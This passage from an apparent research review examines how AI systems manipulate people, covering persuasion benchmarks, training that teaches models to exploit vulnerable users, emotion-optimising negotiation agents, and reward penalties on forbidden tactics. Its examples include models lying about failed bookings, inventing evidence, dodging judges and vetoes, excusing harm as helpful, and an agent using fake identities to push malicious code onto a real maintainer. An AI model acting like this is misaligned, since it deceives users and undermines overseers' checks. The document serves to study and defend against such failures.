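Simulated people can also be too easy to persuade. Liu and colleagues left good causes, such as requests for charity donations, out of PersuSafety because the simulated person agreed so readily that the persuader needed no tactics. PersuSafety therefore provides no evidence about how a fundraising agent would behave after a refusal, which is common among real people.

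The resilient character raises a similar problem. A judge model rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness at 2.76 out of 5 with this character and 4.08 with the emotionally sensitive one. But the researchers had told the model playing the resilient character to resist manipulation and the model playing the sensitive one to give in to guilt, so the difference mainly shows that GPT-4o can follow a character description.

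Simulated people are still useful for comparing persuaders. If two persuaders face the same simulated tenants, a large difference between them probably reflects a real difference in how they behave. But researchers shouldn't apply the absolute rates to real tenants. Akbulut and colleagues sensibly used synthetic conversations to help check their judge, but based their main results on conversations with real participants. Even then, if the manipulation in simulated conversations is more blatant, a judge could do well on them and still miss the subtler kind that real people meet.

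### More recent models

Gemini 3 Pro is newer than the PersuSafety models, though it is already about a year old. In November 2025, Google published results on the efficacy of the model's manipulation in its model card (the document a developer publishes to describe a new model) and in a separate safety report. Akbulut and colleagues later added the propensity results. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and maligning a group of people were the three most common of the eight tactics in both versions of the chatbot.

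These results differ from those of Sabour and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o mostly tried to make people feel good and seldom used guilt. The studies differ in their subjects and lists of tactics as well as their models. The eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted don't include flattery or making people feel good, so their judge could not have found that Gemini preferred those.

The order in which Google published its results was unhelpful to buyers comparing models. They can't tell from efficacy figures alone whether a model changes minds with good arguments or by frightening people. A model card would be more useful if it included how often the model used each tactic, what instructions it had received, and the judge's error rates.

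### Predicting whether someone will change their mind

Shen and colleagues also tested whether a model could read a conversation and predict how far the person's belief had moved. Among existing measures, only the overall persuasiveness rating from PersuSafety tracked the size of the change, and its correlation was only 0.14, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation.

The researchers then gave four language models the conversation, the belief and the person's initial rating of it from 0 to 100. For example, someone who had asked about loneliness would have rated the statement that AI can provide emotional support. Each model had to predict the person's rating after the conversation. The predictions correlated moderately well with the actual changes, but they look less impressive when compared with a rule that always predicts "no change". That rule would have been wrong by just under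 16 points on average, the average size of the change.

| Predictor | Correlation with the actual change | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |
| "No change" for everyone | – | just under 16 |

Only GPT-4o did clearly better than the rule. The other models' predictions were somewhat right about who would move more, but wrong about how far. Such predictions could still help decide which conversations a person should check first.

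Shen and colleagues take the correlations as evidence that the conversation itself contains information about belief change. That is probably right, but the models also had each person's initial rating. Someone who starts at 95 has much more room to move down than up, so a model could achieve some correlation from that rating alone. Giving the models the same ratings without the transcript would show how much. Adding people's age, personality and other details made little consistent difference.

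The predictions were best when the chatbot had personal information and a harmful aim (a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o), and worst when it had personal information and a benign aim (0.18 to 0.34). The researchers suggest that belief change is easier to predict when the persuasion is more obvious. If so, these predictors would work least well on subtle influence, which people are also least likely to notice themselves.

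Even a perfect predictor of belief change could not reliably detect manipulation. The plain message might change the tenant's beliefs a great deal because it tells her about a court hearing she hadn't heard of, while the blaming message might get her to sign without changing any of her beliefs. A developer would need to know both how much a message influenced someone and what about it had that effect.

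### The software maintainer

Tests like PersuSafety give the model a person to persuade. Agents that do other work can also end up pressuring someone, and a test that covers only conversations may miss it. For example, during AISI's July 2026 security test, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve malicious code meant for a real open-source project.

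According to AISI, the agent researched the project's maintainers. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also tried to contact people directly, with messages and files meant to get them to run malicious code. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

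The pressure AISI describes relied on deception and the appearance of wide support, not obviously on fear or guilt. Akbulut and colleagues would probably count it as social conformity pressure. A judge model that read only one account's messages might well miss it, since a comment such as "This fixes the problem for me too" is manipulative only if the same agent wrote the code. As with the 2 a.m. message to the tenant, the judge would need a record of everything the agent had done.

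It is hard to estimate from the incident how often models use emotional pressure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations. But those runs included actions other than emotional pressure, and AISI traced most of the activity to a single agent. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 100 of those messages would leave people with about 40,000 false alarms to read.

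Later models have not all improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made this kind of attack more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and that it created fake identities. Language models simulated everything in these tests, so no real maintainer was involved. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and that newer models behaved better. The two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being evaluated.

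### Models that recognise a test

If a conversation looks like a test, a model might behave better than usual because somebody is probably watching, or worse because nobody seems likely to get hurt. Either would make the results a poor guide to how it behaves with real people.

Mythos 5 seems to be an example of a model behaving worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July test in simulation. The model often concluded, as it had in July, that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. The conclusion was true in the recreation, but the maintainer in July was a real person.

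Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its reasoning about simulations may therefore have been more of an excuse than a confusion that caused the attacks. They found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because an agent that decides on poor grounds that people aren't real could make the same mistake about a real tenant.

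Test awareness could be a particular problem when comparing hidden and visible weaknesses. A letting agency wouldn't normally put a line such as "She dreads being thought a bad mother" in an agent's instructions. A recent model might recognise the line as part of a test and behave better, but only in the version where the weakness is visible. The developer would then see little difference between the two versions, or even less guilt-tripping when the agent knew about the weakness, and might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't exploit people.

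The test would be more realistic if the agent discovered the weakness while working. For instance, the tenant could mention her children in an old email about a broken boiler, or a colleague could have left a note on her file. The developer could also read the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested, though a model may suspect this without writing it down.

With the tenants' permission, the developer could instead take real conversations, cut each one off just after the tenant refused, and have the new model write the next message. The earlier messages would look real because they came from real conversations, and no tenant would receive the reply. But the test would end after one message, so an agent that waits for a second refusal before mentioning the children would pass.

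## Why can training for results teach a model to exploit vulnerable people?

If pressuring people works slightly better than persuading them honestly, reinforcement learning can quickly turn a rare lapse into the agent's usual approach.

### A small advantage, repeated

Suppose again that the landlord's agent earns a reward of 1 for each signature. The plain message earns 0.40 on average, and a pressuring one earns 0.50. Before training, the agent pressures 5% of tenants, which is odds of 1 to 19.

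Suppose also that each training update multiplies those odds by e^0.10, or about 1.105, where 0.10 is the difference between the two rewards. Pressure becomes the more common choice once the odds have grown 19-fold, which takes ln 19 / 0.10, or about 30 updates. Real algorithms take larger or smaller steps, and their steps are much less regular.

| Updates | Share of messages that use pressure | Average reward |
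|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.405 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.413 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.428 |
| 30 | 51% | 0.451 |
| 40 | 74% | 0.474 |
| 60 | 96% | 0.496 |

A developer who looked only at the average reward would see an agent getting steadily better at its job. Starting with a better-behaved agent would delay the change but not prevent it. If the agent pressured only one tenant in 1,000 at first, it would be pressuring more than half of them after about 70 updates. Training can't reinforce a message the agent never sends, but a language model rarely has zero chance of producing a given kind of message.

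Training may reinforce pressure on vulnerable people even though the experiments on fear and guilt found little effect on the average person, because a language model can respond differently to different people. In the earlier example, the frightening message made the one tenant in ten who was panicking 30 percentage points more likely to sign, and the others 3 points less likely. An agent that treated everyone alike would gain only 0.3 points on average from pressure, and would need about 980 updates before it pressured half the tenants.

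An agent that can tell who is panicking learns much faster. Panicking tenants provide a tenth of the conversations, so each update multiplies the odds of pressuring them by e^(0.1 × 0.30), or e^0.03. For the other tenants, each update divides the odds by e^0.027. After 98 updates, the agent pressures half of the panicking tenants and about 0.4% of the rest. Its overall rate of pressure has risen only from 5% to 5.3% of messages, so a developer who checked only that rate would miss the change.

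### Training on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can produce this kind of targeting. The reward was simulated users' approval, similar to the thumbs-up ratings OpenAI used in training its overly flattering GPT-4o update.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. Simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations served as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. The researchers trained the model on both, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 128,000 opening situations, in four kinds of setting:

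- **Therapy talk.** A user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or violent impulses, and wants to give in to it. The model learned to encourage this. When a pharmacist with a lottery habit considered taking medicine from work to sell, the trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to avoid getting caught.
- **Booking assistance.** The model tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and gives a poor rating if told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong.
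- **Action advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or skipping medication. In the simulation, those who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Political questions.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, including extreme ones. It had been fairly sycophantic to begin with.

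The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, so it wasn't limited to one model.

The model in the therapy setting mostly reassured users, because people give good ratings to replies that make them feel better. It exploited distress that users already had, as the landlord's agent did when it told the tenant that signing would make the feeling stop. An agent rewarded for signatures might learn to use fear or guilt instead, but this experiment didn't test that.

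The experiment's main weakness is its simulated users, which Williams and colleagues designed to reward bad behaviour. They concede that other parts of the set-up are also unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that always turn out well. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how often models exploit users in real products. The researchers argue that such an estimate isn't needed, because the problem can arise even if only a small minority of real users give high ratings to bad behaviour.

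They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved chatbots from some of the few companies publicly known to train on user feedback. Nobody has shown that the training caused this behavior. One of these companies makes Chai, which had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells of the five companion apps found to use them.

### Two users in a hundred

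In a second version of the therapy setting, only some users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behaviour. The others preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with notes that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that a smaller share would have prevented this. The model could get the highest possible reward only by treating the two groups differently, since encouraging harmful behaviour in everyone else would have lowered their ratings.

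Because the word "gullible" in the notes may have made gameable users too easy to identify, Williams and colleagues ran further tests with different clues, in which half the users were gameable. In one test, the opening messages were identical for both groups, so the model could tell users apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and, by mistake, in 20% of conversations with the others.

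In another test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to encourage harm in users who liked red, and it learned this faster than with the notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that a safety-trained model may be more careful at first when it reads that someone is gullible.

This makes it harder to protect people by withholding information. A letting agency could remove every mention of anxiety from the tenant's file, and its AI agent might still learn that people who write at night, or apologise twice in one message, are more likely to sign. The agent could learn this without any concept of vulnerability, as long as these clues correlated with higher rewards.

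### Why tests miss it

Suppose a model mistreats the vulnerable 2% of its users every time and never mistreats anyone else. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing no mistreatment. The reviewer would have to read 149 conversations to bring that chance below 5%.

A judge model can read far more conversations, but, as with rare guilt appeals, its false alarms can outnumber the real cases. In 1,000 conversations, a judge that caught all 20 cases of mistreatment and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would report 69, including 49 false alarms. Before training, it would have reported about 50. Two samples of 1,000 from an unchanged model would differ by that much about one time in fourteen, so a developer could reasonably attribute the rise to chance.

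The same judge does much better if the developer chooses the users deliberately. With 50 vulnerable users and 50 others, it would flag all 50 conversations in the first group and two or three in the second. But the developer must know which users to compare, and few would think to sort them by favourite colour. It might be more practical to sort the training conversations by how much their reward has risen and read those with the largest increases.

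Williams and colleagues checked whether standard tests would have caught their models. Two of the tests measure sycophancy, which is whether a model changes its answer or its opinion of a poem to suit the user. A third measures how often a model completes sentences offensively. The scores often didn't change, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

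The models also behaved badly in situations they hadn't been trained on. For example, a model trained only on action advice consistently lied about failed bookings. But the standard tests included nothing like a lonely user asking for permission to drink, so they gave the models few chances to misbehave.

### Two remedies that fell short

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of good and bad replies. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples were up to 75% of the training data. A likely reason is that the safety examples covered other situations, while encouraging a gameable user still earned the best ratings. The added training also made the models look safer than they were, because their scores on the standard tests improved but their treatment of therapy users didn't.

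The second remedy was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed the harmful ones before the model could learn from them. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point scale on which anything scoring above 2 was removed. In a fourth version, they used the removed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four was clearly the best.

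In the booking setting, a veto stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to steer people away from booking. Suppose, for illustration, that admitting the error earns a rating of 0.2, lying earns 0.8, and asking whether the user really wants to visit New York in this weather earns 0.5. If the veto removes the lies, the question about the weather becomes the highest-rated reply left. It is also harder to catch than a lie, because users soon discover that they have no hotel room when they arrive, but may never suspect that they were talked out of a trip.

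To make the veto model as effective as they could, the researchers showed it the failed bookings and told it in its instructions that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. It still let subtle steering through in the booking and action-advice settings.

In the therapy and political settings, the veto removed most of the harmful conversations, and the ones it let through were much milder than the model's usual output. The model still learned to behave harmfully. Perhaps training on these milder conversations over many rounds was enough to push it towards more harmful behaviour. If so, a more accurate judge would help with the booking problem but might not fix this one.

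### Kind reasons for harmful advice

Williams and colleagues wanted to see how a trained model would explain itself, so they asked one to plan its reply in a private scratchpad and to keep questioning why it had chosen its goals. They had trained this model in the therapy setting, with 10% gameable users, without having it write out its reasoning.

One simulated user, a restaurant owner, had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared he would lose his job because he was exhausted. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote in its scratchpad that he could keep his income only by taking the drug, and that a therapist has a duty to make a patient feel worthy and hopeful. It planned not to mention how the drug harmed him. It then told him to take some and not to feel guilty. When the notes described the same man as open to other ways of handling stress,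 the model planned to remind him of the dangers of relapse.

In its scratchpads, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. When asked directly, the same model said that recommending substance use was never excusable. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who talk themselves into what they already want to do. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned similarly in the AISI security test, where it gave poor reasons for concluding that the people it targeted weren't real.

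A developer who searched the scratchpads for bad intentions would find few. The plans would be more revealing, since a plan to hide a drug's dangers from an addict is alarming whatever the motive. But this evidence comes from reading a selection of examples, and the researchers had to use what they call a "very extreme" prompt to get detailed explanations. Written reasoning may also fail to reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the model could have made up these explanations in response to the prompt.

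### Agents that choose an emotion

Nobody asked the model in that experiment to influence people's feelings, but other researchers have deliberately built agents that do so in bargaining and debt collection. Yunbo Long, at the University of Cambridge, led three such projects. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) optimised the emotions of a buyer agent haggling over second-hand goods. *EmoDebt* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did the same for a creditor agent, as did *EQ-Negotiator* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), using a different method.

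Each of these systems has a separate component that picks one of seven emotional states, such as anger, sadness or neutral, and inserts it into the language model's instructions before the next message. The optimisation changes how this component chooses and does not retrain the language model.

| System | What it optimises | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| EvoEmo | The buyer's savings and a quick deal | None in the reward |
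| EmoDebt | Agreement, early repayment and few rounds of talk | None in the reward |
| EQ-Negotiator | The creditor's score in a table of emotional exchanges | Instructions to stay ethical, and a count of manipulative language afterwards |

EvoEmo starts with a population of random emotional strategies, tries each in simulated negotiations, keeps the best, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. The reward for a successful deal is:

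R = α × savings / (1 + log(rounds))

Savings are the share of the possible discount that the buyer won, and α is a fixed weight. Suppose a seller asks $500 for a sofa that cost him $300, and they settle on $400. The buyer has won half the possible discount, so with α set to 1 and natural logarithms, the reward is 0.24 after three rounds or 0.18 after six. If they don't reach a deal, the reward is 0. For a given price and number of rounds, the reward is the same whether the seller agreed because the sofa had a stain or because the buyer shouted at him.

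The evolved strategies saved buyers more than the alternatives in all nine pairings of buyer and seller models, and nearly every negotiation ended in a deal. Even buyers with one fixed negative emotion often did better than buyers with no emotional instructions. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded more to anger and disgust, while DeepSeek sellers conceded more to sadness and fear, so each seller model had different weaknesses that a strategy could exploit. But the researchers tested the strategies on the same opponents used to evolve them, and no people took part.

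Long and colleagues also report that sellers learned manipulative tactics through EvoEmo, such as threatening to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds. That can't be quite right, because only the buyers' strategies evolved, while the sellers kept their ordinary instructions throughout. The sellers must have already had these tactics or used them in response to the buyers' behaviour, and neither would show that the optimisation taught them to manipulate.

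### Faster repayment

EmoDebt's creditor negotiates 100 invented business debts with a debtor played by another language model. After each batch of negotiations, a statistical method estimates which emotional strategies are promising and picks the next one to try. Long and colleagues present this as a defence against debtors who fake distress, although the debtors in their main comparison were given no instructions about emotion.

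In one pairing, the creditor learned to switch from neutral to sadness 96% of the time. The researchers suggest that sadness may elicit sympathy. The average repayment period in that pairing fell from 10.4 times the creditor's target to 1.4 times. If the tenant's landlord had a target of 30 days, the tenant would have six weeks to find $2,400 instead of ten months. This result earns a high reward because the reward doesn't depend on what the debtor can afford.

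The paper's figures for agreements are inconsistent. It gives the average improvement in the success rate as both 46.2% and 31.1%, but its results table shows gains of 11.5 to 17.2 percentage points, averaging about 14. The printed formula also divides by the length of the repayment period, which would reward slow repayment, contradicting the text's description of the method as penalising it. The direction of the results seems clear enough, but their size is doubtful.

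EQ-Negotiator is the most cautious of the three. Its creditor first classifies the debtor's emotion, then uses a table based on psychological research to find the reply that scores best for the creditor. With a frightened debtor, a neutral tone scores 3 and an angry one scores 1, so the table discourages bullying. If at least four of the debtor's last five messages were negative, the system switches to a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that estimates an unseen state from a series of observations. Here, the unseen state is which of four approaches, such as cooperative or confrontational, the creditor should be taking.

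The classifier may be a bigger problem than the table. It is instructed to label a debtor who explains hardship while pushing back as angry, not afraid or sad. If the tenant wrote, "I'm struggling, and I can't manage $200," the system would record anger. Long and colleagues wanted to stop debtors from faking distress to get better terms, but this rule would also mislabel many people whose distress is real.

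The researchers had GPT-5 count manipulative language and psychological pressure in the finished negotiations. Both counts fell when the creditor used EQ-Negotiator. With the small model DeepSeek-7B, psychological pressure fell from 1.00 to 0.85 instances per negotiation. But the negotiations also got shorter, from an average of about 10.0 rounds to 7.2 across the four debtor emotions tested, so pressure per round rose from roughly 0.10 to 0.12. With GPT-4o-mini the improvement looks real, because pressure fell by over 40% while the number of rounds fell by less than 10%.

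### Rewarding a change of mind

An outcome reward arrives only at the end of a conversation, so it can't show which message led to the result. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (October 2026) addressed this by rewarding the persuader after every turn for shifting the listener's views. Minqian Liu, who led the study, also led PersuSafety.

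The listener is a language model, so the researchers can question it without interrupting the conversation. After each reply, they make a temporary copy of the conversation and ask the listener three yes-or-no questions. Has the persuader understood what worries me? Is the persuader persuasive? Am I more open to the proposal than before? The score for each question is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", so it runs from −1 to 1. The reward for a turn is half the change in the average score:

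r_t = (B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2

In one test conversation, a laboratory manager had to persuade a senior scientist to register and repeat a study before publishing it. The manager's third message proposed a specific 30-day plan with no forms or committees. The scientist's scores rose from −0.98 to 0.99 for feeling understood, from −1.00 to −0.64 for persuasiveness, and from −0.96 to 1.00 for openness. The average change was 1.43, so the reward for that message was about 0.72.

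The persuader also receives a final reward of 3 for full agreement, 1 for conditional agreement, −1 for no decision and −3 for refusal. A judge model then adds or subtracts up to 2 points for strategy, based on whether the persuader asked about the listener's concerns, addressed them and changed approach when necessary. This score does not depend on whether the persuader's claims were true.

After training, Qwen3-4B won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 5.0% before training and 35.8% when trained without the belief rewards. It also won 75% of a smaller set of conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna, a listener it hadn't trained on. But doubling the weight of the belief rewards lowered full agreement to 30% at best. The listener's views moved just as far, but the persuader was worse at getting a commitment.

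The model learned behavior that looks more like good salesmanship than exploitation. About 80% of its opening messages asked an open question about the listener's concerns, and later messages offered concrete plans. This may be partly because the simulated listeners had instructions to end the conversation if the persuader only repeated itself or applied emotional pressure. A model that tried to make listeners feel guilty would usually lose the chance of a larger reward.

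This safeguard depends on the listener. The study's listeners resisted for four reasons: firm beliefs, a threat to their identity, dislike of being pushed, and mixed feelings. None of these types describes a person who gives in too easily. If the researchers had included PersuSafety's conflict-averse character, training with the same reward could have reinforced pressuring that character. The opening questions would also have helped the agent find out what the character feared.

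Liu and colleagues leave ethical constraints to future work, but suggest asking whether the listener feels pressured and lowering the persuader's reward when pressure rises. This would help if the pressure lasted until the end of the conversation. But because the formula scores changes in pressure, the agent would lose points for frightening the tenant and get them back when she signed and felt relieved. For the agent to lose points overall, the reward would have to count how much pressure she felt at each turn. Other researchers have proposed rewards that discount any change the agent causes in a person.

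## Can a penalty in the reward stop it?

If outcome rewards encourage pressure, a developer could try to discourage it with a *tactic penalty*, which subtracts an amount from the reward for each forbidden tactic that a judge model finds in a conversation. In the earlier example, the landlord's agent received an average reward of 0.50 with a pressuring message and 0.40 with a plain one. If the penalty for pressure were 0.3 and the judge never made a mistake, the pressuring message would average only 0.20, and training would favour the plain one.

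Judge models make mistakes, and the vetoes that Williams and colleagues tried led to subtler steering. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a penalty works better, using models learning to win criminal cases.

### Training a prosecutor

The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and date from 1674 to 1913. Cheng and colleagues had turned them into persuasion games for *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026). Each game has a charge and a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model can check whether the prosecutor has invented anything. One language model plays the prosecutor and argues for conviction in three rounds. Another plays a juror, who states the probability of guilt after each round. A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn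 one starts at 0.1 and has instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

Wei and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 games and kept 100 for testing. The reward was:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f

Here μ₀ is the juror's starting probability, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and f is a score for following the required answer format.

Before training, the 4B model moved the stubborn juror by 0.49 on average and the 8B model by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both moved the juror by 0.86. The maximum possible was 0.90, so they were winning almost every case, however strong the evidence. The number of different forbidden tactics per game rose by more than a quarter, and the number of invented facts from about one to more than six. In a case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained 4B model invented a handwritten confession and footage from a pub's surveillance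 camera, although the case was set decades before pubs had such cameras.

The prosecutors lied more when the juror was harder to persuade. The 4B model invented evidence in 73% of games after training with the neutral juror, and in nearly all of them after training with the stubborn one. The lying also carried over to tasks the models hadn't trained on, where they played an estate agent and a nutritionist.

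The reward didn't make lying necessary. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games and found that false information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, but so were some permitted tactics, such as logical argument. Lying may have been easier to learn. The juror's instructions helped the lies work, because they said that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that whatever it revealed was true. A real juror would also hear from the defence, but the tenant is more like the model juror, since she may have no way to check what the agent tells her about the landlord's plans.

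### Knowing the rules

Wei and colleagues compared several remedies. The table gives the reduction in forbidden tactics for the 4B and 8B models.

| Remedy | Fewer forbidden tactics (4B / 8B) | When |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions listing permitted and forbidden tactics | 6% / 14% | Before reinforcement learning |
| Instructions, plus imitating the model's own clean arguments | 19% / 27% | Before reinforcement learning |
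| Instructions, plus imitating clean arguments by GPT-5.4-mini | 45% / 16% | Before reinforcement learning |
| Training to recognise invented evidence | Almost none | After 100 steps |
| Instructions and a penalty | 57% / 55% | After 200 steps |
| Instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's arguments and a penalty | 72% / 61% | After 200 steps |

Instructions and clean examples helped at first, but the models soon went back to forbidden tactics when the reward was still only the change in the juror's belief. Models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. In one game, a model with the full list of rules wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims. It then invented a letter dated 1 November 1849 and said it was written a week before an assault that happened on 3 November.

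Wei and colleagues tested whether the prosecutor models realised they were inventing things by showing them made-up claims and asking whether the claims were true. The models got worse at spotting fabrications as training went on, and did worse still when asked in the middle of a trial. The researchers then trained them to tell real evidence from fabrications. The models became almost perfect at this, but used forbidden tactics about as often as before. A model that can recognise a lie still has a reason to tell it if the lie earns a higher reward.

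### What the penalty achieved

The penalised reward was:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f − 0.3 · n

Here n is the number of different forbidden tactics, out of 11, that the judge model found in the game. Ignoring the format score, a prosecutor who moved the juror by 0.8 using two forbidden tactics would score 0.2, while one who moved the juror by 0.4 using none would score 0.4.

The penalty is the only remedy in the table that substantially lowered forbidden tactics while the model was still learning to persuade. But the paper doesn't give the baseline for the reductions of 55% to 72%, which could be the models before reinforcement learning or the models trained on the outcome alone. Suppose a model used four forbidden tactics per game before reinforcement learning and five after outcome-only training. A 57% reduction would leave 1.7 per game if the baseline is four and 2.2 if it is five, and 2.2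 is only 46% below the original four.

The penalised prosecutors were less persuasive. Training increased their effect on the juror by 27% for the 4B model and 26% for the 8B model without GPT-5.4-mini's examples, and by 31% and 49% with them. If the increases without examples are relative to the 0.49 and 0.37 measured before training, those prosecutors moved the juror by roughly 0.62 and 0.47, compared with 0.86 for the unpenalised ones. Not all of that difference is a real loss, because an honest prosecutor should fail to convince a sceptical juror when the evidence is weak, and the unpenalised models hardly ever failed.

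Most of the reduction was in what Wei and colleagues call coercive tactics. The term is misleading here, because one of the most common was "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to conclude, as in "I urge you to update your belief". A model can stop writing such sentences without changing much else. False and distorted evidence was harder to remove. This may be partly because the penalty counted each tactic once per game, so a prosecutor who had invented one witness could invent five more without increasing the penalty. The judge already listed every invented claim, so the researchers could have penalized each one.

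They also tried only one size of penalty, and always with the rules in the prompt, so the experiment can't show how well a penalty works alone or whether a larger one would have removed more of the lies.

### Guilt was allowed

The 11 forbidden tactics include threats, discouragement and social punishment, which means forcing someone to conform through group pressure. The prosecutor may use the other 31 of the 42 listed tactics, including time pressure and "negative emotion appeal", defined as using emotions "such as guilt, fear or anger". The results therefore provide no evidence that a penalty reduces affective exploitation. Guilt appeals could even have become more common as the model replaced forbidden tactics with permitted ones.

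Wei and colleagues adapted an existing list, which had an entry for exploiting someone's vulnerabilities or insecurities. They replaced that entry with three tactics better suited to a courtroom: belief coercion, impersonating an authority, and misstating the rules of the trial. This was reasonable for their purposes, since the juror had no insecurities to exploit, but it removed the entry that would have mattered most to the tenant.

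Using this list to train the landlord's agent would give some odd results. The frightening message would get a penalty for false information, because the tenant won't be on the street by the weekend. The blaming message would probably get none. The plain message might get one, because it says the landlord will go to court, and the definition of a threat includes using "negative consequences to influence someone's behavior". The definition of a negative emotion appeal also mentions negative consequences, so the judge would have to decide whether the court date was a forbidden threat or a permitted appeal.

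The list doesn't cover omissions either. In the case of the stolen bag, a witness testified that she had carried the bag into another room herself. A prosecutor trained with the penalty didn't mention this in its first two rounds, and by the end of them the juror's belief in guilt had risen from 0.10 to 0.82. Prosecutors in the game may choose their evidence, so this broke no rule. The penalty also wouldn't apply to an agent that left out the tenant's right to a court hearing.

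### Who checked the judge?

The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, applied the penalties and counted the forbidden tactics afterwards. No people took part as jurors. Wei and colleagues also tested the trained prosecutors on a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the differences between the remedies were much the same. They don't report results from a different judge.

A prosecutor can get a higher reward either by giving up a tactic or by disguising it. Suppose the judge catches 80% of forbidden tactics before training but only 40% afterwards, because the prosecutor has learned to word them more carefully. If the judge finds 57% fewer forbidden tactics after training, the true reduction is only about 14%.

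The best evidence against this is a check in which computer science PhD students reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them (Cohen's kappa was 0.81). Two of the four models that supplied the games had undergone 100 steps of penalised training, so the students had a chance to notice any disguise those models had learned by then. But the students started from the judge's answers, as PersuSafety's checkers did, and they saw no games from the final models at 200 steps. Agreement was also lower, at 91%, for the six most common tactics. Nearly all the disagreements were about those six, and much of the overall agreement was about tactics that hardly ever occurred.

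A more convincing test would use one judge for training and a different one for evaluation, with a blind human check of the final models.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

A developer can work out the smallest penalty that would make a tactic unprofitable. Let g be the tactic's gain, or how much it adds to the average outcome reward. Let d be the detection rate, the share of conversations containing the tactic that the judge flags. Let a be the false-alarm rate, the share of conversations without the tactic that it flags anyway. With a penalty of λ, using the tactic changes the average reward by:

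g − λd + λa = g − λ(d − a)

The λa term is there because an honest agent pays for false alarms too. The tactic stops being profitable when this change reaches zero, so the break-even penalty is:

λ = g / (d − a)

Suppose guilt appeals add 0.20 to the average reward, and the judge catches half of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The break-even penalty is 0.20 / 0.45, or about 0.44. With a penalty of 0.3, guilt appeals would still raise the reward, so training would keep reinforcing them, only more slowly. If the judge caught 80%, the break-even penalty would be about 0.27, and a penalty of 0.3 would be enough.

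The table adds two harder cases, also with 5% false alarms.

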